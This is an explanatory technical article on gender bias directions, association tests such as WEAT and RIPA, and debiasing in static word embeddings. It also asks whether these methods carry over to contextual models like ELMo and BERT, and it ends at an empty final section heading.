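# Whether gender and social bias subspaces from static word embeddings carry over to contextual language models

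## What are bias directions and association tests?

Language software represents a word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that gives the word's position in a space. Training places words with similar meanings near one another. Because people wrote the training text, their stereotypes also end up in the vectors. In one widely used embedding of the 2010s, for example, *nurse* was closer to female words than to male ones. A bias direction is a line through the space from the words for one social group to the words for another, and a word's position along the line shows which group it is more associated with. The bias direction also came with a remedy, which is to subtract the part of a word's vector that lies along the line. An association test compares how close two lists of words, such as career words and family words, are to male and to female names.

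Researchers developed these methods in 2016 and 2017 for static embeddings, which give each word a single vector. From 2018 on, models such as ELMo and BERT computed a new vector for a word in each sentence, as today's large language models do. Since 2019, researchers have studied whether the direction, the tests and the remedy still work in these contextual models.

### One vector per word, or one per sentence

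A static embedding is a lookup table with one fixed vector for each word. Word2vec (2013) builds the table by training a neural network with a single hidden layer either to predict a word from its neighbours (CBoW) or to predict the neighbours from the word (skip-gram). GloVe (2014) starts from counts of how often words occur near each other. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The finished table can be used on its own, and in the 2010s researchers used such tables in programs for document ranking, sentiment analysis and résumé parsing.

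The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In word2vec, *man* minus *woman* roughly equals *king* minus *queen*, so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by addition and subtraction.

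A static embedding table gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so *bank* has one vector whether it refers to a riverside or a lender. A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. ELMo builds an initial vector from the letters of each word and passes it through two layers of a recurrent network, which runs over the sentence in both directions. BERT and the GPT models use more layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, while a GPT-style model predicts the next word from the words before it. This difference matters for studying gender. BERT produces different vectors for *nurse* in "the nurse finished his shift" and "the nurse finished her shift", but a GPT-style model produces the same vector in both because the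 pronoun comes after *nurse*.

BERT and GPT cut many words into pieces, called subword tokens, each with its own vector, so a researcher who wants one vector for *receptionist* may have to combine several. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) studies ELMo rather than BERT because ELMo returns one vector per word. A test may also need one vector for a whole sentence, and the way to get it differs by model. BERT places a classification marker, CLS, before the first word, and researchers often use the marker's vector to represent the sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for BERT. For GPT, it uses the vector of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. For ELMo, it averages the vectors over the words and then sums over the layers.

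In word2vec, one can compare *engineer* with *he* by looking up each word's vector in a table. In BERT, the same comparison requires choosing a sentence, layer and token, and the result can depend on these choices.

### From ten word pairs to a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News text. The paper takes its title from a result in that embedding, where *man* minus *woman* was close to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*. They scaled every vector to length one and restricted most of the analysis to 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases.

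Their method starts from ten definitional pairs, whose words differ in gender by meaning: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. A single pair would be unreliable because words can have other uses. *Man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and *grandfather* is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". To check the pairs, the team asked crowdworkers for words gendered by definition and words gendered by stereotype, then classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Using she/he, they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones correctly. Every pair was at least 75% accurate on both lists.

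The next step is to centre each pair by subtracting the mean μ of its two vectors from both. For *he* and *she*, this leaves two vectors of equal length and opposite direction, each half the difference between the original vectors. Centring removes everything the two words share, such as being pronouns and referring to people.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the twenty centred vectors vary most, followed by the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first k directions span the bias subspace B. The centring has to be done within each pair. Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the average of all the data, which, for ten she-minus-he differences, would remove the component they have in common.

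Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one direction explained most of the variance in the gender pair differences, so they set k = 1 and called that direction g. They showed the proportions only in a chart. The *Demo* notebook for Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, gives 60.5% for the first component and 12.7% for the second in word2vec, and 53.1% and 18.4% in fastText, another static embedding. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten random vectors instead of the pair differences, the proportions declined only gradually from one component to the next. The gender pairs therefore share a direction, though about 40% of the variance in word2vec lies outside it.

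With g in hand, one can score any word by its cosine with g. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, the direct bias is

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strictly the formula measures bias. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts in full, however small, and at c = 1 the formula gives the average absolute cosine. For 327 occupation words, the result at c = 1 was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. However, a random unit vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations' average was less than twice the value expected by chance.

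Human ratings give better evidence that the lean is meaningful. Ten crowdworkers rated each occupation as stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and the ratings correlated at 0.51 (Spearman's rank correlation) with the occupations' positions on the simple she–he line. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were furthest towards *she*, and maestro, skipper and protege were furthest towards *he*. Projecting the same occupations onto the she–he line of a GloVe embedding gave a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

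Direct bias concerns a neutral word's association with the gender direction. Indirect bias occurs when two neutral words are close to each other because of gender. For example, *receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because *receptionist* and *softball* both lean female. To measure indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from both words' vectors, rescaled the vectors to length one, and computed the fraction of the original similarity that was lost. For *receptionist* and *softball*, it was 67%.

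### Neutralise and equalise

The remedy, hard debiasing, has two parts. Neutralising applies to words that should carry no gender. Write w_B for the component of w in the bias subspace, which for a single direction is (w·g)g. Each neutral word gets the new vector

w_new = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

The subtraction removes the word vector's component along g, and the division restores the vector's length to one. The resulting vector has a cosine of exactly zero with g.

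That alone does not place *babysit* at equal distances from *grandmother* and *grandfather*, because the two may differ in directions other than g. Equalising removes those other differences. For each pair with mean μ, let ν = μ − μ_B be the part of the mean that lies outside the bias subspace. Each member of the pair becomes

w_new = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|

Both words now have the same component outside B and opposite components inside it. In Responsibly's run on word2vec, *he* started at −0.362 along the gender direction and *she* at 0.469; equalising moved them to −0.443 and 0.443. Any neutralised word is then equally far from both. Equalising also removes real distinctions, such as the sense of *grandfather* in which one grandfathers a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer variant that balances removing bias against preserving the original distances,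 and found it less effective.

Someone must decide which words count as neutral. The team listed 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list across the full three-million-word vocabulary. The classifier marked 6,449 words as gender-specific, and the team treated the rest as neutral. They called the choice of words subjective. The classifier can also make mistakes. In Responsibly's run, it marked *teenager* as gender-specific, so the word kept its gender component.

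Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the edit by having a program generate the 150 best analogies to she/he before and after it. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after. For "He is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding gave *nurse* and the edited one gave *physician*. The edit had little effect on other tests. The score on a standard analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0, and scores on two word similarity tests changed by less than half a point.

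The 19% figure is a poor estimate of how biased the embedding was, because the analogy generator cannot return the same word on both sides. Even a perfectly fair embedding could not produce "she is to doctor as he is to doctor". Responsibly warns, following a 2019 critique by Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, that this restriction may create bias that the vectors do not contain. The 19% and 6% figures can still be compared with each other, since both runs used the same generator.

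### The method in two dimensions

As an invented example, let *he* = (0.6, 0.8), *she* = (−0.6, 0.8) and *engineer* = (0.28, 0.96), all vectors of length one. The cosine of *engineer* with *he* is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, and with *she* it is 0.28 × (−0.6) + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.600. Both cosines are high because all three vectors have a large second component, so neither indicates a bias alone, but the difference of 0.336 between them does.

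The mean of *he* and *she* is (0, 0.8). Subtracting it leaves (0.6, 0) for *he* and (−0.6, 0) for *she*, so all the variation is horizontal and the gender direction, from male to female, is g = (−1, 0). The cosine of *engineer* with g is −0.28, so its direct bias is 0.28. Neutralising *engineer* removes its horizontal part, which gives (0, 0.96), and rescales the result to (0, 1). Its cosine with both *he* and *she* is now 0.8. Equalising changes nothing here because the pair was already symmetrical.

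### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology. In the IAT, people sort words as fast as they can under different pairings. Most people are faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as a sign of association. The WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

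The test needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For X and Y one might take male and female names, for A and B career words and family words. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

The test statistic adds these values over X and subtracts their sum over Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over y in Y

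To judge whether chance could produce such a value, one pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) in every possible way, and counts how often a split beats the real one:

p = Pr( s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) )

Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits, which a computer can try in full. With 25 on each side there are over a hundred trillion, and researchers draw a random sample. The effect size is

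d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

In the two-dimensional example, if *he* is the only word in A and *she* is the only word in B, s(*engineer*, A, B) is the gap of 0.336, which falls to zero after projection. More generally, for vectors of length one, s(w, A, B) equals the dot product of w with the vector obtained by subtracting the average of B from the average of A. When the attributes are male and female words, WEAT therefore also measures positions along a gender direction, but this direction is a difference of averages rather than a principal component.

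Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a public GloVe embedding pretrained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies and dropped some names that were too rare in the corpus. The embedding reproduced every association they tested. The table gives five of them, with p-values rounded up.

| Targets | Attributes | d in people (IAT) | d in GloVe | p in GloVe |
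|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |

The two columns of effect sizes are on different scales because the IAT divides by variation among people and WEAT divides by variation among words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft by the same three researchers, likens the embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how those people differ. So a WEAT effect size of 1.81 against an IAT effect size of 0.72 does not mean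 that GloVe is more than twice as biased as the public.

The effect size d measures how cleanly two groups of words separate relative to their own spread. That spread may be tiny, so a large d doesn't imply a large gap in the vector space. The maximum value of d is 2, and with one target word on each side d always reaches that limit, because the difference between two numbers is twice their standard deviation, however close they are. In Responsibly, for example, the career/family test gave d = 2 and p = 0 on a reduced word2vec vocabulary that retained only one male and one female name.

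A related measure in the 2017 paper compares word associations with real-world statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. For names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of people with the name who are women was 0.84. An association with female terms can thus reflect how many women work in an occupation, and the score does not separate this from prejudice. Caliskan and colleagues accordingly used "bias" neutrally, to mean any prior information, and called a bias stereotyped where it comes from aspects of culture that lead to harm.

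### What it means to carry over

A gender direction from word2vec is a list of 300 numbers, so it cannot be applied directly to the BERT model that May and colleagues tested, whose vectors have 1,024. Matching lengths would not be enough, because word2vec's training depends only on the dot products between vectors, and rotating the whole space does not change those. The information each axis holds is therefore arbitrary and can differ between training runs.

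The two-dimensional example shows that removing a bias direction taken from another space can increase the measured bias. Rotating the space by a quarter turn moves *he* to (−0.8, 0.6), *she* to (−0.8, −0.6) and *engineer* to (−0.96, 0.28). The cosines are still 0.936 and 0.600, so the bias is unchanged, but the gender direction is now vertical. Removing the old horizontal direction from *engineer* and rescaling the result to unit length gives (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.6 with *he* and −0.6 with *she*, so the gap grows from 0.336 to 1.2.

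The method for finding a bias direction can carry over to a new model even when the direction itself cannot. To check, one applies the same steps to the new model's own vectors and sees whether they yield a comparable subspace. The subspace is comparable if its first component stands well above the random baseline, separates gendered words not used to fit it, and ranks occupations in much the same order. The method works at least partly across static embeddings, given the correlation of 0.81 between word2vec and GloVe and the dominant first component in fastText. With a contextual model, one must also choose which vectors to use for *he* and *she*, since every sentence and every layer gives a different pair.

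The measurement carries over if the same word lists produce the same associations. Caliskan and colleagues report substantially similar results from a second corpus and embedding, so WEAT carried over between static embeddings. To test contextual models, researchers have put the words into template sentences (SEAT) or sampled many natural sentences containing them (CEAT). A low score in such a model may mean that the model lacks the association, or that cosine similarity measures it poorly, for example because the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. May and colleagues stress that these tests can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Raw direct-bias scores also depend on the number of dimensions. The chance level falls from 0.046 in 300 dimensions to about 0.025 in 1,024, so a wider model can score lower just because it is wider.

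The remedy carries over if removing the subspace has the same effect as it had in word2vec. In word2vec, the edit is made once, to a table of vectors, and every program that later uses the table gets the edited vectors. A contextual model has no table of finished vectors, so debiasing it means subtracting the component anew for each sentence, either from the model's output or at some layer inside it, where later layers may reconstruct gender from the remaining information. The comparison also depends on what the removal achieved in word2vec. Neutralising makes the direct bias of the treated words zero by construction, which shows only that nothing is left along g, and later researchers found bias in static embeddings that had survived the projection.

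## Did one direction hold all the bias in static embeddings?

Hard debiasing removes the component along the gender direction from a neutralised word's vector. If that direction held all the gender bias in word2vec, it should be impossible to tell from the rest of the vector whether the word used to lean male or female. Since 2019, several research teams have found that debiased static embeddings still contain this information. A debiasing method that only partly works on BERT may therefore be doing about as well as it did on word2vec.

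### What the projection left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two debiased embeddings. One was the hard-debiased word2vec of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other was GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 with a modified objective that pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, so that users can drop that coordinate.

Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, then took the 500 remaining words that leaned most male in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most female. They grouped these words using k-means, which clusters points by distance without using labels. In the original word2vec embedding, the two clusters matched the words' gender lean with 99.9% accuracy. In the debiased version, they still matched with 92.5% accuracy, where chance would give about 50%. For GN-GloVe, accuracy was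 85.6%, compared with 100% for a standard GloVe embedding of the same corpus.

They also used a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries to classify words by their original gender lean, given only their vectors. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. In word2vec, accuracy fell from 98.25% before debiasing to 88.88% after. It was 98.65% in standard GloVe and 96.53% in GN-GloVe.

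The words in these tests are extreme cases. *Petite*, *mums* and *breastfeeding* are near the top of the female list, and *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman* are near the top of the male one. Several of the male words come from sports reporting, so the clusters may partly reflect topic. Gonen and Goldberg did not repeat the test with words from the extremes of an unrelated direction, which would have shown how much clustering to expect from topic alone.

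Their occupation test is less vulnerable to this problem. For each occupation, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours originally leaned male. In word2vec, the correlation between this count and the occupation's original position on the gender direction was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

### Why stereotyped words stay together

For vectors of length one, the similarity of two words is the product of their components along g plus their similarity in all other directions. Projecting out g removes only the product. Suppose, for illustration, that *nurse* and *receptionist* each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and 0.5 with each other. Removing g takes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 off their dot product, and after rescaling, their cosine is about 0.45. The two words are still close, because people write about them in similar contexts.

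Removing the gender direction leaves the similarity between most pairs of neutral words nearly unchanged. *Nurse* no longer leans towards *she*, but its neighbours still include *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) lists similar neighbourhoods in an unedited GloVe embedding, where *homemaker*, *housewife* and *waitress* are among the eight nearest neighbours of *schoolteacher*. Their method projects out the gender direction and also pushes such words apart.

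The indirect-bias measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues cannot detect these surviving neighbourhoods. It counts only the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender direction g is removed, so it is zero for every pair of neutralised words.

Gonen and Goldberg regard the neighbourhoods that remain after debiasing as the more serious practical problem. A résumé may contain no pronouns, but if a screening program learns from past decisions to favour some male-leaning words, it can extend that preference to their neighbours, even after the gender direction is removed.

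### How much survived?

The often-cited clustering figure of 92.5% for hard-debiased word2vec is not very stable. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, repeated the test with the same number of words and got 74.3%. For a hard-debiased GloVe embedding of Wikipedia they got 62.1%. They also found GN-GloVe more clustered than hard-debiased word2vec, at 99.7% or more with or without its gender coordinate, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had found it less clustered.

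Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. One difference is that they did not scale the vectors to length one, and k-means may be sensitive to such choices because it finds only the most prominent split in the data. A low score shows that gender is no longer the main division among the words, but a trained classifier may still be able to detect it from the vectors.

Word frequency strongly affects where a word lies in the embedding space, and "Double-Hard Debias" tries to correct for this. Sampling the sentences containing *boy* twice and retraining GloVe changed the length of the *boy* minus *girl* vector by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* minus *woman*. The method therefore subtracts one of the embedding's leading principal components, which tend to reflect frequency, before finding and removing the gender direction.

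On GloVe, this lowered clustering accuracy to 55.5%, close to chance. However, they had chosen the component to subtract because it lowered accuracy the most on the same 1,000 words, so the result overstates how well the method works. The WEAT effect size for career and family words fell only slightly, from 1.81 in the original GloVe to 1.55 after ordinary hard debiasing and 1.53 after the two-step version.

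### When projection provably works

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that projection can remove bias completely under certain conditions. The proof relies on GloVe and skip-gram word2vec both approximating a large table M, in which each entry M(w, x) is a logarithmic measure of how often words w and x occur together. Both models learn a word vector and a context vector for every word, and training fits the dot product of w's word vector and x's context vector to M(w, x).

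Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair such as *he* and *she* if M(w, *he*) = M(w, *she*). The proof then takes three steps:

1. If the vectors reproduce M exactly, w is unbiased when its dot product with the difference between the two context vectors is zero.
2. Under further assumptions about the geometry, the context vectors are a constant multiple of the word vectors. The condition becomes w · (*he* − *she*) = 0.
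3. Projecting *he* − *she* out of w makes this dot product zero. The table that the edited vectors reproduce is therefore unbiased with respect to the pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not meet the conditions for this guarantee. They scaled the vectors to length one, so the dot products no longer reproduce M. They also removed only the first principal component of the ten pair differences, but the guarantee requires removing every direction the differences span, up to ten. Even unscaled vectors generally cannot reproduce M exactly, because 300 numbers per word are too few to store a table with an entry for every pair of words.

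The guarantee covers only the pairs on the list. If *policeman* minus *policewoman* points in a different direction from *man* minus *woman*, a word can be neutral between *man* and *woman* and still be more strongly associated with *policeman* than with *policewoman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

But a longer list of pairs might not break up the clusters. The definition of an unbiased word covers only its ties to gendered words, not the tie between *nurse* and *receptionist*. The theorem and the clustering result are compatible because they concern different kinds of bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test whether removing the full span would disperse the clusters.

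Ethayarajh and colleagues found a practical fault in how the original procedure chose words to neutralise. Bolukbasi and colleagues' classifier marked *wolf cub* as gender-specific and missed *godfather*. Among strongly gendered analogies, neutralising words on this basis preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, such as king : queen :: man : woman. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead neutralised a word only if it lay further along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor* and *midwife*, than along the direction built from definitional pairs. This rule, used with the same projection method, preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

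### How WEAT can mislead, and RIPA as an alternative

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used their definition of an unbiased word to criticise WEAT. An unbiased word has equal dot products with x and y, but WEAT uses cosines, which divide those products by the lengths of x and y. In these embeddings, a vector's length depends on the word's frequency. Suppose w has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with both x and y, whose lengths are 2 and 2.5. The cosines are then 0.5 and 0.4, so WEAT measures an association that is not in the table M.

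The effect is small for pairs such as *man* and *woman*, which are about equally common, but it may not be for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their argument doesn't quite support this, since unequal vector lengths can also hide an association. For example, if w had a dot product of 1.25 with y, both cosines would be 0.5.

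They also showed that the choice of attribute words can reverse a result. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both results had an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0, but each test used only one target word per side, so the effect size always has its maximum magnitude and p can only be 0 or 0.5. The gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues use eight target words per side, which makes them much harder to manipulate this way.

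As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA):

β(w; b) = w · b

Here b is a vector of length one, found in the same way as g. Unlike direct bias, RIPA keeps the sign and does not divide by the length of w. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) describes this as normalising by the gender pair instead of by the word. If the vector for *engineer* in the earlier two-dimensional example were twice as long, its cosine with the gender direction would stay at −0.28, but its RIPA would go from −0.28 to −0.56.

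Keeping the length gives RIPA a statistical meaning. For skip-gram word2vec and a single pair (x, y), it is proportional to

log( p(w|x) / p(w|y) )

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. One can calculate this ratio from the corpus and compare it with the RIPA of the trained vectors, to see what training added. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for an embedding of Wikipedia, averaging over ten gender pairs. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring its sign.

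| Words | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 gendered by definition or appropriately | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training barely changed the gender association of neutral words but nearly doubled it for stereotyped ones. *Nurse*, for example, went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values indicate a female association. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect similarity. Word2vec places two words close together if they share many context words, even if they seldom occur together, and this also keeps *nurse* near *receptionist*.

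A word with no component along the gender direction b has a RIPA of zero, whatever its neighbours are, so RIPA would miss the bias that Gonen and Goldberg found. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA also needs words that come in pairs.

### Is the gender subspace flat or curved?

Projection assumes that gender occupies a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. If the structure were curved, projection would miss part of it, which could explain the remaining bias. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this possibility with kernel principal component analysis. A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product two vectors would have after being mapped into a larger space, where a curved pattern can become straight. The method finds and removes the bias subspace in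 that larger space using only kernel values. With a linear kernel, it reduces to the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

They neutralised every word in word2vec and GloVe and compared the linear version with several curved ones. Two of the curved kernels, the radial basis function (RBF) and the Laplace kernel, gave these results:

| Test | Original | Linear | RBF | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
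| Gender classifier, word2vec | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Gender classifier, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| Occupations' neighbours, word2vec (correlation) | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.708 |
| WEAT career/family, word2vec (d) | 1.622 | 1.327 | 1.321 | 1.311 |
| WEAT mathematics/arts, word2vec (d) | 0.998 | −0.540 | −0.755 | −0.024 |

The curved versions did no better overall, and the Laplace kernel was much worse on the GloVe classifier. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, though some other non-linear method might still do better. Their first claim is stronger than the results in the table support. A classifier accuracy of 70% and a career/family effect of 1.3 show that substantial bias remained, and it remained with the kernels too. The experiment is better evidence that curvature, at least of the kinds these kernels can describe,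 is not why the projection leaves bias behind. All the versions learned the subspace from definitional pairs, which may have limited them all.

Two of Vargas and Cotterell's figures disagree with other work. One is their classifier's accuracy of 70.2% on debiased word2vec. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, a support vector machine trained on the same number of words, still reached 88.88%. Vargas and Cotterell do not explain the difference. They computed corrected dot products themselves, while Gonen and Goldberg used the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the gap.

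A likelier explanation for the mathematics/arts result is the choice of attribute words. The effect size dropped below zero for Vargas and Cotterell, but Wang and colleagues still measured 1.57 after hard debiasing word2vec, down from 1.82. Wang and colleagues used male and female first names as attributes. Vargas and Cotterell's starting value is close to the 1.06 that Caliskan and colleagues obtained in GloVe with terms such as *he* and *she*, which suggests that Vargas and Cotterell used those terms too. Removing a direction by projection works best on the words that define it. First names also differ in other directions, where the association survives.

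### One component or many?

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) examines how many directions debiasing would have to remove. They computed the principal components of definitional pair differences in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, then removed them both cumulatively and individually. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. At each step they measured direct bias, WEAT, how far the vectors had moved and how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same.

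Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, and removing any other component alone had a negligible effect. This is weak evidence that the bias is one-dimensional, because direct bias measures only what lies along the gender direction.

The WEAT score fell more slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, and no single component accounted for it. As they removed more, the words also lost more of their original neighbours. They conclude that gender bias is not purely low-rank, meaning that a few directions do not contain all of it. They report WEAT only as normalised curves, without effect sizes or p-values, so readers cannot tell how much association remained at any step.

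This conclusion is compatible with Vargas and Cotterell's, because a flat subspace can have many dimensions. Their kernel experiment tested the subspace's shape, while Kresin and colleagues varied its number of dimensions. But they took every component from definitional pairs, so their experiment doesn't show that a larger flat subspace would fail. Removing more of those components would still leave any direction that separates *nurse* from *surgeon* but not *she* from *he*.

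## Can a gender direction be found in contextual models?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the gender direction in word2vec using only ten pairs of vectors from a lookup table. In a contextual model, researchers must also choose which sentences to use, which layer to take vectors from and which word's vectors to compare. Teams have made different choices, which explains much of their disagreement over how many gender components these models have.

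### Adapting the recipe to sentences

The usual approach is to take a real sentence that contains a gendered word and make a copy with the opposite word, such as "she finished the report" and "he finished the report". The rest of the recipe has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and take the vectors at the same position and the same layer.
2. Subtract one vector from the other. The sentences share all their other words, so most of the information about topic and grammar cancels.
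3. Repeat this for many sentences, and either average the results for each word pair or keep every difference.
4. Apply principal component analysis and check whether one component stands well above the rest.

The choice in step 3 between averaging the differences and keeping each one affects the result. Each difference partly reflects how the swap interacts with that particular sentence. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of this variation, which otherwise counts as variance outside the gender direction. A study that keeps every difference will therefore tend to find a less dominant first component, even in the same model.

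As with static pairs, subtracting the mean of all the differences in step 4 would remove what they share. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), a study of static embeddings, avoids this by using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions without subtracting a mean. The early studies of ELMo and BERT mention only principal component analysis of the differences. If their software subtracted the mean and every difference was taken in the same direction, from male to female, the first component would describe how the gender difference varies between sentences, not the difference itself.

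### ELMo: two components or one?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled 400 sentences with at least one gendered word from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts. They made a second version of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, then compared the vectors of the occupation words in the two versions. For "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", this means comparing the vector of *secretary* when the sentence has *she* with its vector when the sentence has *he*.

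The analysis gave two large components. To interpret them, Zhao and colleagues plotted occupation words from a few sentence pairs. The first component separated sentences with male pronouns from those with female pronouns. The second separated *lawyer* and *developer* from *cashier* and *nurse*. Zhao and colleagues named the components contextual gender and occupational gender, though the only evidence for the second name is a plot of a few chosen words.

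Basta and colleagues sampled sentences from a news corpus that contained a word from the definitional pairs, then swapped that word for its counterpart, such as *she* for *he*. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's. One principal component of these differences explained much more of the variance than the others, whereas for random words the variance explained declined gradually from one component to the next.

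The two results do not conflict, because the two methods cancel different things. Write the vector of an occupation word o, in a sentence whose pronoun has gender c, as

v(o, c) = b(o) + a(c) + i(o, c)

Here b(o) is the part that does not depend on the pronoun, a(c) is the pronoun's effect on every occupation alike, and i(o, c) is any effect specific to the combination. Swapping the pronoun and subtracting gives

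v(o, she) − v(o, he) = [a(she) − a(he)] + [i(o, she) − i(o, he)]

The term b(o) cancels, which removes any fixed association between *nurse* and women. The occupation's stereotype can appear in a second component only if the pronoun affects *nurse* and *lawyer* differently, for example if *he* moves *nurse* further than it moves *lawyer*. Other differences between the sentences, such as the distance from the pronoun to the occupation word, could also produce a second component. Basta and colleagues swapped *she* for *he* and compared those two words. Because that change is much the same in every sentence, one would expect a single dominant component.

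The first component stood out less from the others in ELMo than in word2vec. Basta and colleagues suggest that this may indicate less bias, but that doesn't follow. *She* and *he* differ in gender by definition, so a strong component there is not a bias, and variation between sentences would weaken it in any contextual model.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether gender information spreads from a pronoun to an occupation word's vector. They collected 601 cases in which an occupation word and a gendered word refer to the same person, as in "the engineer went back to her home", and added a gender-swapped copy of each. They trained a support vector machine to predict the person's gender from the occupation word's vector alone. It was correct on 95.1% of the held-out male cases and 80.6% of the held-out female cases.

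Both figures are far above 50%, so ELMo's vector for *engineer* contains the pronoun's gender. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo represents male gender more accurately. However, they held out only 62 cases before swapping, so the gap amounts to about nine sentences. Moving a two-way classifier's boundary can also raise its accuracy on one gender and lower it on the other, so the gap may mean only that the classifier labelled unclear cases male.

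ELMo's training text gives some reason to expect a male bias in the model. The text contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Even with stereotypically female occupations, male pronouns occur more than twice as often as female ones (81,000 to 36,000).

### Why five measures of ELMo disagree

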